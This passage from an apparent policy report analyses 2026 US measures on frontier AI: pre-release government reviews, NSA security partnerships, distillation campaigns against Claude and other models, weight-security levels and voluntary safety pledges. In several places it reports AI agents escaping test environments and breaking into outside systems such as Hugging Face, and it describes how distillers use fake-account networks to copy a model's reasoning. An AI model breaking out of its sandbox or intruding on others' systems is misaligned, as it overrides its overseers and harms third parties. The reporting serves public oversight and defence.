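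It is also unclear who will pay for the clearinghouse. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for it in its 2027 budget. The Service also warned that collecting so much sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers. A list of real, unpatched flaws would be especially valuable to them. The NSA might want to use some of those flaws for spying, and the order has no rule on whether the agency may keep a flaw off the list of those to be patched.

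Section 2 also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This could help organizations that developers would never choose as partners, although a small hospital would still need someone who can act on what the model finds.

### Early reviews in June and July

The administration started restricting models before it had finished writing the rules. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, treated these controls and the order's voluntary preview as parts of the same development.

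ONCD and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), published on June 25, called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Forlini reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9 after working closely with the government. The request may have delayed the release by up to about two weeks, but OpenAI's original launch date isn't clear.

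Google said on July 21 that it had also given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. So within about seven weeks of the order, three leading developers had gone through some kind of government review, each on different terms. Those differences were a reason for a standard procedure. The companies also wanted to know early whether a model they were building would be covered.

### The August framework

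The agencies had until August 1 to write the procedure. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline but would not describe the procedure or say when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The next day officials presented the framework at the White House to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and some smaller firms. Axios reported in September that the companies could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory.

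People briefed at the meeting outlined the framework to Axios. A covered frontier model is a closed model (one whose weights the developer does not share) with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risk", though the framework does not clearly define either term. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit near-final versions of their models.

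Testing a nearly finished model lets testers see the safeguards real users will face, but it leaves less time for big changes. It also would not have prevented the July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during the company's own tests, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. This is weaker than a signed commitment, and there seems to be no public list of the companies that have formally joined or of the models reviewed since August. OpenAI's Astra is an obvious candidate to have been reviewed. It came out around the beginning of September and was the first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk.

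A month after the meeting, people in the industry still had basic questions about how to contact the government, who would review a model and which models were covered. One of Axios' sources said the government's definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean". That may be enough for three or four developers who talk to officials every week, but a smaller company that wasn't at the meeting would have no way of knowing whether its models were covered.

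In September, ONCD also asked for US agencies to test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. The order similarly has the government see a model before any other outsider. If American testers take the full 30 days and the British can only start afterwards, the developer must either delay its release or give the British less time, unless the two countries divide the work. The British institute has a much larger budget than CAISI and has received credit for more of the flaws that developers disclose, so putting it second could leave some flaws undiscovered for longer.

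### The struggle over who tests

Officials had been competing over this work since at least the spring. On May 5, Commerce announced CAISI's second round of testing agreements. The same day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, and that ONCD had a plan for the Pentagon to test them. Commerce took its announcement down within a week.

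The order then gave the main decision to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and left Commerce with a consulting role. A week later, on June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of June 26. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the agency and publish as much of its research as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and shows American businesses the weaknesses of Chinese models. Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and only copied in Commerce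 Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI. This suggests that Budd thought the decision lay with the White House.

His argument is strongest for the Chinese models. Many of them are free to download, so foreign governments can test them themselves, and CAISI reveals little by publishing its results. A report on an unreleased American model could be much more sensitive because it might explain how to get around the safeguards. The administration could have kept those reports secret while still publishing the rest.

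In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director that month, though it is unclear whether his resignation was connected to the dispute. CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.3, so the halt wasn't complete. But on November 8 the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. In the same story, the AP revealed that CAISI had begun reporting informally to a White House office.

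According to an AP story carried by ABC News, the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science advisers. Neither replaces a tester's published results. Because CAISI still formally reports to Commerce, an informal reporting line also makes it harder to tell who is responsible if someone softens or delays a finding.

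The White House had gained influence relative to Commerce, but ONCD was not in a strong position. Congress gave the office few powers of its own, and Frazier argued that its influence depends on the director's closeness to the president. Its budget allows for 85 staff, and Cairncross, its director, had no technical background in cybersecurity. He left in November (Otto 2026, *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*).

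Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to run ONCD for the time being. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is seeking Senate confirmation as the permanent director, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force. For now, when the NSA's director consults the national cyber director about which models to cover, he is consulting the official who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. The order seems to have been designed to draw on a wider range of opinion.

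CISA, the civilian agency that works most closely with power companies and hospitals, has little visible part in the new arrangements. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that the agency was missing from public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force. Experts told him that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

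### What has to be secret

There are good reasons to classify the benchmark. If the tasks leaked, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become much less informative. A foreign intelligence service could also learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA and which ones it can't yet measure. Keeping the threshold secret also makes it harder for a developer to aim for a score just below it.

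These reasons don't apply to the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the rules for taking part, and an attacker gains very little from knowing which office a company should contact or how long a review lasts. The White House official defended the decision by saying that just because something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. That is true, but it isn't a reason to keep this document private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" can't regulate such important technology.

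Officials could also say that keeping the text private lets them move faster. A private text is easier to change when the models change, and a company may speak more freely about its weaknesses if it doesn't expect them to be made public. But publishing a general procedure would still allow both. CAISI has publicly summarized its agreements with developers while keeping the details of most tests confidential.

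Secrecy also favors the companies that officials briefed. Other firms may decide not to take part because they know too little about the terms, people in the industry told Semafor. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The choice of trusted partners can also favor some companies, because a security company with early access to a powerful model can improve its products before its competitors can. The Trump administration says that it does not pick winners and losers, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing who the partners are and why officials accepted them.

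The bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the reviews. If the NSA examines a model and the developer releases it a month later, the public doesn't know whether the testers found nothing, found a problem that the company fixed, or found one that it ignored. The government could publish a short statement for each model, with the dates of the review, the types of risk examined and whether the developer had dealt with the serious findings. These statements would show whether the reviews are happening at all, and would give attackers little help.

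### What the reviews leave out

The order's benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model could fall below the threshold and still be unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon, or be hard for its own developer to control. CAISI's agreements cover some of these risks, but the agency lost influence in 2026.

Hacking was a sensible place to start because Mythos had just shown that the danger was real, and testers can check fairly quickly whether a model has broken into a computer. It is much harder to establish whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The framework's reported definition also refers to national security risks in general, which may allow broader reviews. Since "national security risks" has no clear definition, a developer can't tell whether to expect a broader review.

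The exemption for open models is harder to defend. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can copy them, strip out the safeguards and run the model privately, and neither the developer nor the government can recall the copies. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. Officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering whether to include open models, according to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

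Chinese developers, which make many of the best open models, would have little reason to volunteer in any case. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework could never have been the "right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. If the framework included open models, it would still cover those from American companies, but it might put these companies at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals that don't wait for a review.

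The framework that officials presented in August also had no process for companies to report incidents to the public. This was a strange omission so soon after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The American framework mainly provides for a single review of a model shortly before release, and problems that occur before or after that review might go unreported.

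### When a voluntary review is hard to refuse

Sacks's worry that a voluntary scheme could turn into licensing was reasonable. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

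A developer that declined a voluntary review in August would have known that Commerce had forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June, that the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back another model, and that the Pentagon was trying to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain. The executive order's clause against licensing would not have helped Anthropic, because Commerce relied on export law, not on section 3. A company might reasonably conclude that the safest way to avoid an order like the one Commerce gave Anthropic is to agree to a review and do whatever the reviewers suggest.

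This doesn't make the framework a licensing system, because a company can still release a model without asking. A licensing agency could normally forbid that. The pressure is strongest for a developer with large federal contracts and weak for a small one that sells nothing to the government. The opposite worry is also reasonable, since the Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part.

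Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the May draft by arguing that without a formal process, the government would get access through back channels, on terms that officials made up for each case. They thought avoiding this justified the risk that a voluntary scheme would later become mandatory. Their argument supports the order more strongly than the framework that followed, because the framework's unpublished procedure and vague definitions leave officials almost as free to treat each company differently as they were in April.

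Some members of Congress want to base the reviews on a statute instead. Representative Lori Trahan sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led federal oversight system. Nolan quoted her as saying that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A law could impose binding duties on developers, which many of them would dislike, but they could at least read the rules and challenge in court an official who exceeded them. Section 5 of Trump's order gives them no right to bring such a challenge.

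## Federal help in protecting developers from theft and attack

NSPM-11, the memorandum on military and intelligence AI that Trump signed three days after EO 14409, offers developers federal help against spies and hackers. It does so because reviewing a model before release doesn't help if someone has already stolen it. The offer is one paragraph, section 4(c), and companies can decline it.

### What thieves want

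A developer's most valuable possession is usually the weights of its best model, because a thief who copies them gets a finished product without paying for the training. Training methods are worth stealing too, because a rival who knows which experiments failed can skip them. Rosen and Covino also count training data and data centers as targets, and an intruder in a data center could do damage as well as copy files. Staff have the passwords and know the methods, so a spy may try to bribe or threaten them, or get a job at the company. Nextgov reported in December 2026 that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there.

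The attackers include criminals, competitors and disgruntled employees, but US officials worry most about China. In May 2026 Rosen and Covino estimated that China's AI industry was seven or eight months behind the American frontier. Stolen weights could close that gap immediately, until the next American model came out. Rosen and Covino also judged that most frontier companies were still vulnerable to the more capable state and criminal attackers.

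The Washington Times (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike attributed more than 58% of targeted, state-sponsored attacks on technology companies to Chinese hackers. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. We also can't tell from a percentage how many attacks there were or how many succeeded.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when a rival does it secretly and against the developer's terms of use. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights, so even perfect security for them wouldn't prevent it.

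Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese attacker has to go through a reseller. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described resellers that run large networks of fake accounts and replace the ones Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once and mixed the attackers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The attacker then sends huge numbers of prompts about the few skills it wants, such as writing code. It can train its own model on Claude's answers. It can also have Claude invent practice tasks or grade its model's attempts at them for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, because a model can learn more from the reasoning than from the answer alone.

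Distillation can't replace most of a large model's training, but it can replace much of the later stage, in which a developer trains the model to reason and use tools after it has learned language. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. As an illustration, if an average exchange yielded 1,000 tokens, sixteen million exchanges would yield 16 billion.

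Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of three campaigns or groups of campaigns. It announced the earliest in February 2026. Ingham (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of "illicitly" extracting its Claude AI* that the company told US lawmakers about another in June. The Jerusalem Post covered the largest in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

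| Accused | Exchanges | Fake accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax (February announcement) | 16 million | 24,000 | About 670 |
| Operators linked to Alibaba (June letter) | 29 million | 25,000 | About 1,200 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 3,500 | About 43,000 |

The two Alibaba cases may overlap. At its peak, the largest campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or one from each account about every 100 seconds. A legitimate business whose software calls Claude automatically could easily match that rate, so volume alone is weak evidence of theft. Anthropic looks for many accounts that send near-identical prompts about the same narrow skill.

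MiniMax's campaign, with more than 13 million exchanges, is probably the best documented. Anthropic noticed it before MiniMax released the model it was training, traced it through technical data about the requests, and matched its timing to MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek is much more famous but accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, or 1% of the February total.

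Anthropic competes with these companies and cited the attacks as a reason to keep restricting chip exports to China, so it isn't a neutral source. The US government has since backed Anthropic's main claim. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The six were the four above plus StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the copying.

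The agencies also concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' work, not a supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which can't show how much of a model's ability came from distillation. Some of the advisory's dates also conflict. It says DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release those two models until August and September that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. The basic accusation is still credible, but the advisory doesn't reliably show how good Chinese developers would be without American models.

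In April, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of stealing AI secrets on an industrial scale (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). He said the administration would warn companies about attacks, let them coordinate their defenses, develop good practices with them and look for ways to hold the attackers accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would frighten any Chinese lab. Anthropic's largest case began in May, after the announcement, which supports his view.

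The September advisory recommended better detection and more information sharing between companies. It also suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected attackers, so that the answers are less useful for training. This could work well, but a developer that wrongly suspects an honest customer would give that customer worse answers without saying so.

### NSPM-11 and the memorandum it replaced

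The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers much more than theft. It organizes the government's policy on military and intelligence AI under four "pillars":

- Adoption means giving staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation means adjusting commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers to the agencies' needs, and building systems internally where commercial ones won't do.
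- Assurance means making sure that systems are reliable and controllable, and it includes the clauses on suppliers that followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.
- Accountability bars agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

The memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which Biden issued on October 24, 2024. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, says NSM-25 prioritized safety, security and talent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 said NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. The second criticism was out of date by June, because the Pentagon had announced agreements in May to use eight AI companies' products on its classified networks.

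The two presidents' policies on theft differ less than the fact sheet implies. Biden's NSM-25 also directed agencies to give AI developers timely information about hacking and foreign spying. Trump's version lists more kinds of help and gives the NSA's AI Security Center the central role.

The bigger change is in the limits on the government's own use of AI. The Biden administration had listed prohibited uses in a framework that accompanied NSM-25, and NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". Officials had 90 days to write a new policy and a classified annex. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, argued that the new memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* replied that it heavily emphasizes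 security, resilience and accountability. This reply mostly doesn't address EPIC's complaint, because an agency can protect an AI system from foreign hackers and still use it to spy on Americans.

### The six kinds of help in section 4(c)

Section 4(c) required the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, by October 3, 2026. The agencies can choose what the partnerships contain, because the section lists only what a partnership "may include". The section provides no new money.

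**Threat intelligence.** A company sees the attacks on its own systems. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and the FBI investigates break-ins at many companies, so they may learn that a foreign service is interested in a particular engineer or supplier before an attack. They can also connect attacks that a distiller has spread over several developers and cloud companies. But much of this intelligence is secret, and a very specific warning could reveal how the NSA got it. NNSA solved a similar problem by writing a list of nuclear warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see.

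Developers can already hire security firms to test their defenses by attacking their systems. In a joint red-team exercise, the NSA would carry out the attack. Its staff break into well-defended foreign networks, using some techniques unknown outside the government, so they could imitate Chinese intelligence much better than a commercial firm could. But the NSA might hold back its best techniques, since its targets could learn to block them from a developer that had learned to do so. In that case, a developer that passed the exercise could overestimate its security.

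An AI developer vetting a job applicant can call references and search public records. The government can also check the applicant against intelligence files and records of foreign contacts, which no private company can see. This could expose someone who has a convincing false identity. It is less useful when a foreign intelligence service approaches an honest employee years after the check.

Section 4(c) limits joint research to work that companies "cannot undertake alone". The government can pay for research with no obvious commercial return and test the results in classified laboratories. Rosen and Covino suggest research on tamper-resistant hardware and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it. They also want a small trial of running a model under very strict security, to find out what it costs. The trial would be a good place to start, because developers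 now have to guess how much slower and more expensive such security would make their service.

**Data center security.** The government has spent decades protecting buildings that hold nuclear and intelligence secrets, and its specialists know how foreign services plant listening devices or tamper with equipment before delivery. Most commercial data centers were designed to keep out burglars and ordinary hackers, and their owners have little experience with states that would bribe a contractor or alter a shipment of chips. Rosen and Covino want the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to speed up work on technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

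**Support like that given to defense contractors.** According to Horizon, the AI Security Center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already works with military suppliers. The NSA gives these suppliers free services, such as a filter that blocks connections to internet addresses known to belong to attackers. A large developer could buy or build a similar filter, but without the NSA's list of addresses. This support is the easiest of the six to provide, since the NSA would only have to extend an existing program to new members.

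### Five levels of security for model weights

In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a think tank, proposed a scale for judging how well a developer protects its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* defines each of the scale's five levels by the attackers that a developer at that level should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
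| 2 | Individual professional hackers | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence services on routine operations | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable services on their top priorities | $1 billion |

Developers' public statements put them around the middle of this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted security measures aimed at criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but explicitly excluded the most sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically. This is close to level 3. In its safety framework from the same year, Google used RAND's levels directly, recommending level 2 for models that could greatly help hackers and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Google did not claim to have reached level 4. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security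 around their most capable models, but gave no level.

One of Anthropic's measures in 2025 was to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. It works because weights are enormous and answers are small. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes of 8 bits each. Over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, it would take

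2 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁷ = 1.6 million seconds

or about 18 days, which gives the company a decent chance of noticing. The same connection could still carry about 200 answers of a thousand words every second, so customers wouldn't suffer much.

A criminal gang might give up at this point, but an intelligence service with a billion dollars could bribe the person who sets the limit, tamper with the equipment that enforces it, or send someone to steal the drives. Nevo and colleagues therefore thought that developers would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach level 5. A company can't check its staff against intelligence files to find spies, and some of the hardware level 5 requires didn't exist in 2024.

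Level 5 also conflicts with how developers make money. Weights are safest in a sealed facility with no internet connection, but a commercial model has to answer millions of people online. Developers could keep their newest internal models at a higher level than the ones they sell. This would help most in the months before a release, when the model is furthest ahead of its rivals.

### What the agencies had set up by December

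There seems to be no public list of companies that have joined a partnership under section 4(c). On December 8, more than two months after the deadline, the NSA said it was collaborating with AI companies against foreign spies who "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The statement, quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), named no company and described no program. The NSA issued the statement to answer unfavorable news reports, so it's weak evidence that the agencies have set up everything in section 4(c).

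The September advisory is the most concrete result so far. It publicly named the accused and described their methods, making the information available to every company, including those without a partnership. Any more specific information the agencies gave individual developers would be secret.

Officials have a better reason for secrecy here than they did with the August framework for reviewing models, because describing a company's defenses would help its attackers. But they could safely say how many companies have joined and how others can apply.

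### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Developers can also warn the government. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in encryption, and they told the government before they told the public on December 5, 2026. On December 2, the NSA issued a warning that urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies confirmed in their joint statement that the NSA's warning referred to their discoveries.

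The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software company can't patch them in the usual way, and users have to switch to a different method. The new standards use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems moving sooner. One reason to hurry is that spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, and a later switch won't protect messages they have already copied.

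Telling the government first was sensible. Somebody who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker and waits for a fix before publishing, but nobody owns a widely used encryption method. The government could check the findings and warn many organizations at once. However, the NSA could have used the weaknesses for spying. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the NSA knew before it warned anyone. Its public call for a faster switch is fairly good evidence that it put defense first in this case.

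The findings are also worth stealing, and they are much harder to protect than model weights. A mathematical method might fill only a few pages, so a limit on outgoing data wouldn't slow a thief down, and a researcher could simply remember the main idea. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping customers develop similar attacks.

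The NSA apparently wanted more. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, listed rules the agency was reportedly considering. Researchers would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work with AI, the NSA would get the first look at significant findings, and developers would have to limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), which also cited Reuters, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their work in this area.

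The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, pointed out that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The general denial therefore does not rule out a pause in that field.

### Control, vetting and favoritism

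The reported rules are the best evidence for the worry that security help will turn into state control. Requiring clearances would let the government decide who can work on a subject, and requiring researchers to show the NSA their findings before publication would let it delay their release. In October Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was still warning against overregulating AI and calling for deeper collaboration with industry (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*). Two months later, an agency that had offered companies voluntary help was reportedly considering rules for them.

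There is a serious case for some control over AI encryption research. A method for breaking common encryption could do enormous damage if misused, and the government already restricts who can work on nuclear weapons design. But a bomb design is of little use without rare materials, while a foreign lab with a good model could find a way to break encryption by itself. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that industry leaders and independent experts thought controls would harm national security.

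These critics are probably right about the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and a clearance rule would exclude most of those experts. Restricting who can see a working attack until users have switched to a safe method is much easier to defend, and the companies were already doing that voluntarily. A duty to report serious findings quickly to the government would also hinder research very little, if the agency receiving them had a deadline for warning the public.

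Vetting raises a different problem because it affects employees who never agreed to a partnership. AI companies employ many foreign nationals. In June the Commerce Department treated Anthropic's foreign staff as a security concern when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the government quietly advises a company against hiring someone, that person may never learn the reason or get a chance to correct a mistake. Section 4(c) has no rules on what information officials may collect about employees, how long they may keep it or how a rejected applicant can appeal.

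A developer that does no vetting makes it easier for a spy to get hired and steal its model weights, and a theft would hurt its honest employees too. Most staff don't need access to the weights. A company could request federal checks only on those who do, tell them in advance, and move anyone who declines to other work. Most employees would then not be checked, but the people a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit would be.

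The help may also favor large companies. Section 4(c) is about "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", which nearly always belong to a handful of rich developers. Free support from the NSA would go to the firms best able to pay for their own security, and customers might take a partnership as a sign of quality. The government can reasonably answer that it should protect the models whose theft would do the most harm, and that a startup whose model is two years behind the frontier doesn't need a defense against a billion-dollar operation to steal it.

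This answer is weaker for the cheaper kinds of help. The NSA already supports small military suppliers, because attackers often get into a large company through a small one. AI developers also rely on smaller firms, for example to write training data or test their models, and those firms may hold passwords or early copies of a model. The NSA could offer these firms its filter and warnings at little extra cost, and keep the vetting and red-team exercises for the few companies whose weights a foreign government would spend heavily to steal.

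## The safety pledges of 2023 and 2026

Presidents Biden and Trump each persuaded AI companies to make public promises about safety, Biden starting in July 2023 and Trump in September 2026. Neither set of promises came with a penalty for breaking them. The 2026 promises have more checks, though it is too early to know how well those checks will work.

### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The 16 companies promised to:

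1. test their models for dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with governments and with each other;
3. protect the weights of models they had not released;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways to identify audio and images made by AI;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests;
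7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. support AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July signers limited these promises to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model released by then. A smaller company could have signed on those terms and never built a model they covered. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signer's own best one, so the promises would cover most companies' next big release.

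The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments, so they formally still apply. The White House never set up a way to check whether the companies were keeping them, and the companies had to report their progress only on the sixth commitment.

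### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside whether companies had kept the commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The promise about model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company got a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports didn't count.

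The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13% (4 points), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, took the top six places. They are also some of the richest companies on the list, so their membership may not explain much of their lead.

The 16 companies averaged 17% on securing model weights, earning eight of the 48 points available across three questions each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

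The other 11 may still protect their weights. A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses to potential attackers. Some signers mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

The study is a better measure of how open the companies are than of how safe they are, so a high score can also mislead. A company earns the point for insider threats by documenting a program, whether or not the program would catch a competent spy. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company like Anthropic would probably have tested its models for dangers anyway.

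It is still useful evidence about how to write a pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as keeping them, apply to companies that can carry them out, and require public evidence, such as a report after six months.

### The accord of September 29, 2026

Trump's accord followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that models had got out of their test environments, and leaders of several developers called for slower progress. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

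After a lunch at the White House, Trump released a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which he also calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 pledge but not this one.

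Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four steps, which the signers call "layers":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they behave, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems by themselves.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
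3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

This is a sensible arrangement, similar to how large banks manage risk. Each group checks the one before it, and the last has authority over the executives who want to release the product. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee of this kind would have given the worried staff someone else to tell. It would probably help less at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors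 who oppose him.

The signers wrote that the four steps would give the public confidence in the technology, but none of the steps requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model that does badly.

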